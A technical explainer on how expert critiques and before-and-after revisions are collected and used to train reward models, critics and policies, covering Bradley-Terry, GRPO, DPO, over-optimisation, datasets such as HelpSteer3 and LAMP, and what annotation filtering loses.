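# Expert critiques and revisions as training data for reward models and critics: what the evidence shows for scalable oversight

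## What do a critique and a revision add to a simple preference?

An expert critique is a written account of what is wrong with a model's output. The expert may also rewrite the output, and the original and rewritten versions together form a revision pair. Developers use critiques and revision pairs to train reward models, which score other models' outputs, and critics, which write critiques themselves. The aim is to use a small amount of expert feedback to evaluate far more outputs than the experts could read.

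Most training on human judgement uses simple preferences, without critiques or revisions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Labellers wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model had produced. The researchers used these rankings for further training, but a ranking doesn't record why a labeller preferred one answer to another.

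### The oversight problem

Scalable oversight means supervising AI models whose outputs are too difficult or too numerous for people to check unaided, and these two problems need different remedies.

Some outputs are too hard for any available person to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples machine code, folded proteins, and actions whose effects appear late, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Hiring more reviewers does not help, because none of them can tell a good output from a bad one.

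Experts can judge other outputs, but there are too many for them to review. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) focuses on this case, in which only a small group can judge well or each full evaluation takes too long. In that paper, training models directly on an expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. At ten minutes each, a person would need about eight years of full-time work to score them.

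A reward model that accurately copies expert judgements is enough when experts can judge the outputs but there are too many for them to review. When no one can judge the outputs unaided, there are no expert judgements to copy, and any assistance has to help people reach judgements they could not reach alone. A method may therefore save a great deal of expert time and still do nothing for the harder problem of judging those outputs.

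### One answer and the records it leaves

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an AI model whether ibuprofen is suitable for a sprained ankle. The model recommends the usual dose of ibuprofen, advises taking it with food to protect the stomach, and tells the user to rest and ice the ankle.

A pharmacist reads the answer and writes a critique: "Recommending ibuprofen is unsafe because taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and taking it with food does not remove that risk. Suggest paracetamol for a few days instead. The advice on rest and ice is fine."

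The pharmacist then revises the answer: "Avoid ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin, because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer for a few days. Check with your pharmacist if you need it for longer. Rest the ankle and put ice on it."

| Record | In the example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The revised answer is better | One comparison for a reward model |
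| Located fault | The ibuprofen recommendation, because of bleeding risk | Shows which part of the answer was wrong, and why |
| Target text | The revised answer | A text for a model to imitate |
| Pair | The original and the revised answer | Two texts for the same prompt, in a known order |

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Suppose the pharmacist had only marked the revised answer as better. That mark would fit the true explanation, but also a preference for answers that open with a warning, mention a pharmacist, or leave out doses. Many more comparisons would rule out some of these explanations, but not a preference for a feature that usually accompanies good answers, since the labels would be the same either way. The critique identifies the drug interaction as the problem and the advice on rest and ice as sound, which a label on the whole answer cannot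 do.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, then adjusting it until its scores agree with people's comparisons. The link between scores and comparisons is normally the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

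Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a probability. If the revised answer scores 1.2 and the original 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts that a judge would choose the revised answer about 69% of the time.

Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.37. If the scores had been reversed, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss about 1.17, so training would have changed the scores more.

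Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give a preference probability of 0.69, as do any two scores 0.8 apart. This limits oversight, because a high score does not mean that an answer is safe. If both answers had unsafely recommended ibuprofen, one would still have scored higher.

### Using the score, and using it too hard

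The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning does change it. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and many of the experiments on critiques use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works as follows:

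1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64.
2. A reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

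Suppose four answers to the warfarin question score 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. Their average is 0.8 and their standard deviation is about 0.32. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Using the group's average as the baseline removes the need to train a separate model to predict how well an answer should score.

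The division can also exaggerate small differences between scores. If four answers score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the best of them gets an advantage of about 1.41, more than the best answer got in the group with real differences. A difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the reward model. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division for this reason, but it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed.

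Both best-of-N and GRPO can lead to over-optimisation, which is selecting or training against an imperfect reward until its score rises while true quality falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, an over-optimised policy also scores well on new examples, but the reward model's scores are wrong. For example, if a reward model had learned to favour any mention of a pharmacist, training against it could produce a policy that refers every user to one, including those who only asked how long to ice an injury.

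Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels in the necessary quantity would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on those labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the score from the "human" rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N the curve followed a simple formula:

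true reward = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. By this formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. More comparisons gave a better result and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

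However, additional comparisons help less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This formula closely fitted their results from tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. At that rate, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by at most about a quarter.

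The theory does not show that richer feedback would raise the upper limit. It treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other's, so a judgement on one answer carries no information about answers that nobody has judged. The proof of the limit would hold even if annotators gave exact scores instead of comparisons. A critique can do better only if it makes a point that applies to other answers. For example, the point about ibuprofen and warfarin applies to thousands of answers that the pharmacist will never see, but it helps with those only if the reward model learns to apply it.

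### Training on the text itself

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no reward model. It trains a model to imitate given texts, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss for each target token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "Avoid" a probability of 0.25 as the first word of the revised answer, that word adds about 1.39 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it would add about 0.11. The original answer isn't used in the calculation, so SFT on the revision shows the model what to write but not what to stop writing.

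Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt with a label saying which is better, and a revision pair can serve as one. For each pair the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

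- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other answer.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training.
- β sets how strongly training holds the policy close to the reference. It is not the β in the over-optimisation formula.

At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the logarithm is 2 for the revised answer and −3 for the original. With β = 0.1, the difference multiplied by β is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47.

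The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual RLHF objective, high reward with a penalty for drift, and worked out the best policy for any given reward. Reversing that result expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels.

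If the two logarithms were −1 and −6, the loss would again be 0.47, even though the policy would now be less likely to write the good answer than before training. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more, and that it is not well understood which outputs become more likely instead. DPO has also performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but it remains popular because it is much simpler to run.

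### How written feedback enters training

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed the research programme behind much of this work, which was to learn a reward model from a user's feedback and train an agent against it. They assumed that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Where people could not judge outcomes, earlier agents would help them evaluate later ones. They also suggested giving feedback in natural language, arguing that people find it efficient and that it might generalise more predictably. They had no experiments on written critiques to support the proposal.

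If judging an output is easier than producing one, a critique should be easier for an expert to write than a revision, because a critique is a judgement. A revision requires the expert to produce the correct output, which may be slow, and may be impossible on the tasks where oversight matters most.

A critique can avoid that difficulty by serving as an instruction to a model, which then writes the revision. A few projects from 2016 onwards had trained models on written feedback, mainly to rank candidate outputs. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used it to generate better outputs. They wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts, and a language model used that feedback to produce 20 revisions of each summary. They kept the revision closest in meaning to the feedback and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those revisions. Evaluators preferred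 the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used 100 posts and each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is suggestive at best.

The clearer result is that the revisions used points from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing the feedback. But the method depends on a model that can act on criticism. In a test of removing particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports the same pattern. That size threshold is specific to models of that period, but a newer model could still misread the pharmacist's critique and introduce a new error that no expert has seen.

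A critique can also be a text to imitate, with SFT on pairs of answers and critiques training a critic to write similar critiques of new answers. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (2024) trained smaller models on critiques from GPT-4. The critic received a document, a response to it and one sentence from that response, and learned to reproduce GPT-4's feedback on the sentence. Imitation readily teaches a critic the form of a critique, but the critic may still miss the fault in an unfamiliar answer, and fluent wording can hide that failure.

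Finally, a grader can score generated critiques against an expert's. A critic writes several critiques of the warfarin answer, and the grader, usually another model, compares each with the pharmacist's. A critique that identifies the bleeding risk scores higher than one that complains about the tone, even if both conclude that the answer is poor. If training rewarded only the verdict, both would earn the same reward. GRPO can then train the critic on the grader's scores. The same approach suits a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its verdict. However, a critic gets no credit for finding a real fault that the pharmacist missed, and may lose marks for it.

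### Who counts as an expert

In this literature, "experts" include credentialed professionals, such as the pharmacist, whose training lets them notice what others would miss, and annotators who have passed a company's screening and follow its guidelines. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected enough critiques and edits from annotators to train dedicated feedback and edit models. But a careful annotator without medical knowledge might well have approved the ibuprofen answer, which is clear, polite and correct about the dose.

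In many experiments the expert is a stronger language model. Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1 to judge short stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and Claude Opus 4.5 to judge research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. This makes experiments affordable and lets researchers measure exactly how much of the expert's judgement a method recovers. The results are reasonable evidence on how to make the most of scarce supervision, but weaker evidence on human experts, who tire, disagree and write less. They also leave open how to supervise the strongest model available, since there is no stronger model to act as the expert. Model experts are not perfectly consistent either. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

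## How are expert critiques and revisions collected?

HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, contains critiques and revisions of AI answers. Wang and colleagues collected them from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Other projects differ in who revises an answer, what experts write down, and how they handle disagreement among experts.

### From prompt to revision in HelpSteer3

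The prompts came from real conversations between users and chatbots. They covered general questions, science, coding, and 13 languages other than English. Two different models answered each prompt, and the answers then went through these steps:

1. Three to five annotators critiqued each answer in 50 to 250 words. Every critique opened by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Annotators could search the web but could not use a language model.
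2. The researchers kept the three critiques whose helpfulness ratings agreed most. If even those three were far apart, they dropped the task.
3. A separate pool of annotators revised the answer using the critiques, and summarised what they had changed. Answers that most critics had rated perfectly helpful or not helpful skipped this step, because the former needed no improvement and the latter needed a complete rewrite.
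4. A language model compared each summary of changes with the critiques, and the researchers removed any critique that the revision had not addressed.

HelpSteer3 required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for coding questions. Requirements were lower for general questions, which accounted for 46% of the critiqued answers, so non-specialists did much of the annotation.

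| Part of HelpSteer3 | Answers covered | What it holds for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 81,642 | Three critiques |
| Revisions | 14,461 | The original, the revision and an average of 2.3 critiques |
| Comparisons of revisions | 3,274 | One revision that followed the critiques and one that did not |

There are roughly 245,000 critiques, three per answer. They average 438 characters, or about 70 words, which is close to the minimum. Fewer than one in five of the critiqued answers have a revision. The revisions are about as long as the originals except in coding, where they are about a third longer, probably because editors added comments and handled more unusual cases.

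### Revisions that ignored the critiques

Early in the project, many editors disregarded the critiques and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the critics were right much more often than the editors. They blamed the incentives, because an editor who accepts that an answer has a serious fault must then fix it, while a critic loses nothing by pointing it out.

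Deleting text is also easier than writing it. On average, rejected revisions were 122 characters shorter than the originals, while accepted ones were 33 characters longer. But the standard deviation was more than 700 characters for both, so length alone would not identify a bad revision.

Incentives may not be the whole explanation. For general questions, 44% of the editors were in Mexico, compared with 3% of the critics, so recruitment or training could also have differed.

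Annotators later redid the rejected work, which left a bad and a good revision of the same answer. These pairs became the 3,274 comparisons, all from general and science questions. A revision counted as good if it followed the critiques, so if an editor correctly overruled a mistaken critique, that revision would still be labeled the worse one.

When one person critiques an answer and another revises it, the critic can be frank about large faults, but the reviser may not understand or accept the criticism. In the warfarin example, the pharmacist does both jobs, which avoids that problem but gives the pharmacist a reason to overlook faults that would take a long time to fix.

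### LAMP: revisions without written reasons

LAMP is a collection of AI-written paragraphs that writers have revised, with no separate critics. To build it, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024, *Can AI writing be salvaged?*) recruited 18 writers with formal training in creative writing, mostly in fiction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the paragraphs, about 80% of which were literary fiction.

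The writers selected any phrase they disliked, rewrote it, and assigned the change to one of seven categories, such as cliché, purple prose or lack of specific detail. The categories came from an earlier study in which eight writers labelled problems in their own words. They fitted well, as writers chose "other" for only 10 of 8,035 edits. The original collection covered 1,057 paragraphs, with an average of nearly eight edits each. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) reports 1,282 pairs.

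Writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, which gives a measure of how much the revision helped that HelpSteer3 lacks. But the writers were grading their own edits, and the researchers intended the scores partly to motivate them, so a higher second score is weak evidence that another reader would see an improvement.

The writers labeled faults with categories such as "cliché" but did not record why a phrase failed in its paragraph. When the researchers later needed explanations to train reward models on LAMP, they collected five examples from two professional writers and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate the rest. The generated explanations are therefore the model's guesses at what the expert was thinking.

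### Critiques from working professionals

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) at Microsoft left all the revising to a language model. They asked 411 finance professionals to compare three AI answers to questions about publicly traded companies, choose the best, and suggest improvements to it. They collected 3,853 critiques on 520 questions. The researchers call the participants "semi-expert" because they selected them for experience with business briefs rather than deep knowledge of accounting or valuation.

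The suggested improvements averaged 12 words, and about a third were blank or no longer than five words. Participants commented only on the answer they preferred, so serious faults in the other two usually went unrecorded. Seven to ten people commented on each question, but the model that processed their comments also reduced them to their main themes, so it could easily drop a point that only one person raised. HelpSteer3's editors, by contrast, received the retained critiques in full.

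The researchers then tested whether the critiques were worth collecting. A language model revised some answers using the critiques and others using only the votes for the best answer. In a blind test, 100 other professionals rated both kinds of revision above the best original answers and about equal to each other overall, though the critiques led to more finance-specific improvements. Longer critiques might have helped more.

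Some professionals correct AI outputs as part of their normal work. Doctors who use AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, have to check the drafts before signing them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 of these notes from more than 50 specialties. The edits come from practising clinicians with a real patient in mind and cost almost nothing extra to collect, but they are not public.

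Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes are also harder to use than commissioned revisions. The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain information with no basis in the model's input, such as a recent test result or an unrecorded conversation. The added information may well be correct, but a model that learns to reproduce it may learn to invent similar details. Clinicians' editing habits also vary. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 13.5% of clinicians as heavy editors, who changed about eight times as many lay terms as most of their colleagues did.

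*From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) used another set of clinical records, which has critiques but no revisions. It covers about 22,000 visits for which clinicians left a comment and a rating of one to five stars. Commenting was optional, so the records may over-represent clinicians who felt strongly about a note.

Public code reviews provide similar records. Developers comment on particular lines of a proposed change, and the author, which may be an AI agent, can then revise it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined 400 developers who had repeatedly reviewed the work of five AI coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews contained 10,104 human comments on specific lines, an average of less than one per review. An approval without comments may mean that the code was sound or that the reviewer barely read it. Some comments are not critiques, and *These Aren't the Reviews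 You're Looking For* (2026) separates those that steer an agent or trigger automated tools from other human review.

### What expert time costs

Writing a good answer from scratch usually takes more of an expert's time than any other task. For the legal benchmark *PLawBench* (2026), 39 lawyers and doctoral candidates spent an average of three hours per item preparing questions and reference answers. Thorough judging can also be slow. In *ProMedical* (2026), licensed physicians took about half an hour to compare each pair of medical answers against detailed criteria.

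| Task | Who did it | Time per item | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare three finance answers and comment on the best (Ling and colleagues) | Finance professionals | 2–3 minutes | $1.50 |
| Revise and score a paragraph (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Trained writers | About 7 minutes | $4 |
| Judge one simulated edit to a hospital summary (Jeong and colleagues) | Nurse practitioners | 18 minutes | Not given |
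| Compare two medical answers (*ProMedical*) | Licensed physicians | About 30 minutes | $4 |

The finance critiques were cheap partly because people wrote little. Each question needed several participants, which raised the cost per question to roughly $10 to $15. *ProMedical* paid the equivalent of $8 an hour, whereas *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. At the US rate, each *ProMedical* comparison would have cost $100.

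Wang and colleagues do not give pay rates for HelpSteer3, but paying physicians $200 an hour to spend ten minutes on each of its 245,000 critiques would cost about $8 million. Collections of that size therefore tend to rely on annotators rather than specialists, whose collections tend to be small.

Quality control adds to the work of collecting expert annotations. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians marked each step of AI-written solutions as correct or incorrect, and each set of marks then went through three more rounds of human review. The work took more than 500 hours, even though the mathematicians could consult official solutions, which they would not have had for unsolved problems.

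### What the filters remove

HelpSteer3's rule of keeping the three most similar judgements came from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset of scores. *HelpSteer2* started with three annotators per task and added two more when their helpfulness scores were far apart. Across all stages of quality control, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations. They also dropped about 10% of the tasks because the remaining annotators still disagreed too much.

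Agreement on helpfulness scores improved as a result. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the most similar scores, and to 0.79 after they dropped the disputed tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for preference labels on HelpSteer3's prompts and answers, again after filtering. Part of this agreement comes from better annotation and part from deleting disagreements.

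Adding annotators can make a disputed answer look less disputed. If five annotators rate an answer on a five-level scale, at least three of their ratings will be within two levels of each other, even if all five ratings are different.

Suppose four annotators without medical training call the ibuprofen answer perfectly helpful, and the pharmacist calls it not helpful. The filter keeps three favourable critiques and discards the pharmacist's. The answer never goes to an editor because most annotators rated it perfect. A critic trained on the remaining critiques would learn to praise a dangerous answer.

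Wang and colleagues adopted the rule because, in the early critiques they read, a lone annotator who disagreed with four others was usually mistaken. That pattern may hold on average but fail when only a specialist would notice the fault, which is when expert critiques matter most.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with HelpSteer2, reports that annotators had conflicting preferences on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2's unfiltered annotations. The researchers read a sample of these conflicts and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to 44% of the conflicts, formatting to 32%, and errors in the answers to 24%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or unclear prompts, but if the sample is representative, about 6% of all pairs involved an error that some annotators had missed or thought less serious.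 A filter that uses only ratings cannot distinguish these pairs from disagreements about formatting. Sending disputed answers to a specialist would preserve more of the correct minority objections, but would cost more.

In *JuICE* (2026), native speakers mark cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers, and a marked error stays in the dataset only if every human validator agrees that it is an error. This rule suits a benchmark, where wrongly marked errors would distort the scores, but it removes any subtle error that even one validator fails to recognise.

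Other filters affect which kinds of revision a model can learn from:

- Leaving out answers with very low ratings removes examples of how to replace a hopeless answer.
- Removing critiques that the editor did not address may remove the most demanding ones, since editors had a reason to avoid large changes.
- Reversing clinicians' unsupported edits, as Jeong and colleagues propose, removes true information along with the risk of teaching a model to invent it.
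- HelpSteer3 skipped prompts that needed answers of more than 2,000 words, because these would have taken annotators too long. Long outputs are also among the hardest for people to check unaided.

Annotators also miss faults, and filtering their critiques cannot recover what they missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) revisited an older set of human-written explanations of factual errors in summaries. A language model suggested errors that the explanations had left out, and the researchers checked each suggestion. The number of confirmed errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original explanations had missed nearly a quarter of them. A critic trained on those explanations would have learned to overlook the same errors.

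## What can a model learn from a before-and-after pair?

A revision pair can train a model to imitate the revised text, to prefer it to the original, or to write answers that need less editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares these three methods for the records that a writing assistant produces in ordinary use: a prompt, the assistant's answer and the user's edited version. Users edit because they need the text, so developers don't have to pay for the edits.

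Take a short pair for the patient on warfarin:

- Original: "You can take ibuprofen for the pain."
- Revised: "You can take paracetamol for the pain."

SFT uses only the revised sentence, and DPO uses both the original and the revised sentence. The remaining method uses the pair to calculate an edit cost, which is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the revision, divided by the number of words in the original. Here it is one word out of seven, or about 0.14. A cost model learns to predict this number for new answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write answers with a low predicted cost.

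The edit cost measures how much the user changed, not how much the change mattered. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol" could prevent a serious bleed, but it has the same edit cost as replacing "pain" with "ache". If the user leaves an answer unedited because they didn't notice its errors, the edit cost is zero.

### What an edit implies about preferences

To analyse the three methods, Misra and colleagues needed an assumption about how people edit. They call it the balance equation:

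q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

- x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two possible answers.
- q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y will edit it into y′.
- π\* is the best policy, meaning the one that best combines a low expected edit cost with staying close to the original model, π_ref.

Suppose the best policy gives the paracetamol sentence a probability of 0.30 and the ibuprofen sentence 0.01. The user must then be 30 times as likely to change ibuprofen to paracetamol as to make the opposite change.

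The Bradley-Terry model follows in four steps:

1. A pair made up of these two sentences can arise in two ways. Either the model writes y and the user changes it to y′, or the model writes y′ and the user changes it to y.
2. The probability that y′ is the revised sentence is therefore π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) / [π_ref(y) q(y′ | y) + π_ref(y′) q(y | y′)], leaving out x for brevity.
3. By the balance equation, π\*(y′) and π\*(y) can replace the two editing probabilities.
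4. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(−c(y)/β), where c(y) is the expected edit cost of y and β sets how strongly the policy stays close to the original model. Substituting this makes π_ref cancel, which leaves:

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ( (c(y) − c(y′)) / β )

If the expected costs are 0.5 and 0.1 and β is 0.2, the probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. The derivation matters because DPO relies on Bradley-Terry, and analyses of DPO usually assume that the model wrote both answers, whereas here the user wrote one of them.

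A consistent expert violates the assumption, however. No competent pharmacist would change paracetamol to ibuprofen for this patient, so the opposite edit has zero probability. The balance equation can hold only if the best policy never writes the ibuprofen sentence, but the formula in step 4 gives a nonzero probability to every answer the original model can write. Bradley-Terry has the same limitation, since σ never reaches 1, but it is still a useful approximation. Edits that have little to do with quality are a bigger problem. The HelpSteer3 editors who ignored critiques tended to shorten answers, and under the balance equation those cuts would count as evidence of what a good answer looks like.

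### When each method needs least data

Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least some minimum chance, γ, of turning any answer they receive into the best one. The more an editor fixes, the higher γ is. One round of editing then closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the model's outputs and the best policy's. If γ is 0.3, for example, at most 70% of the gap remains.

The paper has one theorem for each method:

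| Method | Needs least data when | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Users turn most answers into nearly ideal ones, or the model is already close to ideal | Extra data cannot remove the faults that users leave in |
| DPO | The pairs cover the ways in which candidate policies differ | Poor coverage sharply raises the number of pairs needed |
| Edit cost | The original model sometimes writes very good answers, and a simple rule predicts the cost | Complicated costs, or good answers that the model almost never writes |

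If editors remove the ibuprofen but leave a wrong paracetamol dose, a model that imitates their revisions perfectly will write the wrong dose too. In theory, DPO is not limited to the quality of the revisions, because the revised answer only needs to be better than the original.

These theorems give only upper bounds on how much data each method needs, so they cannot prove that one method needs less than another. The edit-cost theorem also covers a method that uses a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate. That estimate is impractical to compute, and the researchers did not run the method.

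### A test with simulated users

Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and the larger Qwen3 32B played a user who edited them. The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences for each type of source text, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. Thorough editors applied the whole list, while partial editors applied a random selection from it. Each model trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then wrote 200 texts for a thorough editor, even if its training data came from partial editors.

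The table gives the average edit cost, so lower is better. The edit cost can exceed 1 because a user may add more words than the original contained.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
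| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during the test | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory suggests, SFT on summaries worked far better with thorough editors than with partial ones. The evidence that DPO works better than SFT with partial editors is weaker. SFT's 0.93 varied by 0.19 between training runs, so it overlaps with DPO's 0.83. When Llama 3.3 70B played the user in the test, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.78.

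DPO did better than SFT in both email conditions, but on summaries from thorough editors it was worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring the cost.

Combining the losses gave by far the best summaries. For emails, it merely matched DPO when the editors were thorough, and was barely better than no training when they were partial. Choosing among the trained models based on the edits they received avoided the worst results but was not the best option in any column.

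The edits came from a simulated user, and Misra and colleagues leave a human study to future work. A simulated user with a fixed list of preferences is more consistent than an expert. Most of the preferences were about style, which takes many words to change, so the results are weak evidence about errors that an expert could correct with one word.

### Evidence from human translators

Professionals routinely correct machine translations, so translation offers evidence from real editors. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 7,000 corrected English–German translations and 9,290 English–Russian ones. Instead of DPO, they used a related loss that aims for a fixed gap between the original and corrected translations. They chose it because the corrected version is always the preferred one, and DPO would keep widening the gap.

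Before training, the model scored 65 out of 100 on an automatic measure of English–Russian translation quality. Preference training alone raised the score to 73, and SFT alone raised it to 94. SFT followed by training with a combined loss raised it to 95, slightly above the score of the human corrections. The differences for English–German were much smaller because the model could already translate into German.

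Preference training changes the relative probability of two texts. If the model is unlikely to write either, the revised text can become more likely than the original and still almost never appear. Before training, the model often translated its instructions, instead of the source text, into Russian, a mistake that the pairs did not address. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly argues that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of good answers that are missing from the pairs. These results favour starting with SFT when the model cannot yet do the task, and adding a preference loss afterwards.

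### Where the probability goes

In ordinary preference data, the policy often generates both answers. In a revision pair, it generates only the original, so the revision may contain words the policy would rarely produce. The original and the revision also share most of their words.

In the ibuprofen pair, "You can take" adds the same amount to both answers' terms in the DPO formula, so it cancels out. "For the pain" follows a different drug name in each sentence, so it may not cancel exactly, but most of the signal comes from the drug name. This is an advantage over two independently written answers, which would also differ in length, tone and layout, and DPO could teach the model to prefer any of those differences.

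But the formula does not control where the probability goes. Suppose training changes the policy's probabilities for the word after "You can take" as follows:

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| paracetamol | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| aspirin | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Paracetamol was half as likely as ibuprofen and is now four times as likely. With β = 0.1, and counting only this word, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. But the policy now usually recommends aspirin, which, like ibuprofen, raises the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin.

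Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced failures of this kind in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In another experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%.

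The researchers traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. Measures of word overlap did not identify the harmful pairs, so a revision is not dangerous just because it changes few words. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. With expert revisions, however, this would discard feedback that developers had paid for, possibly including the subtlest corrections.

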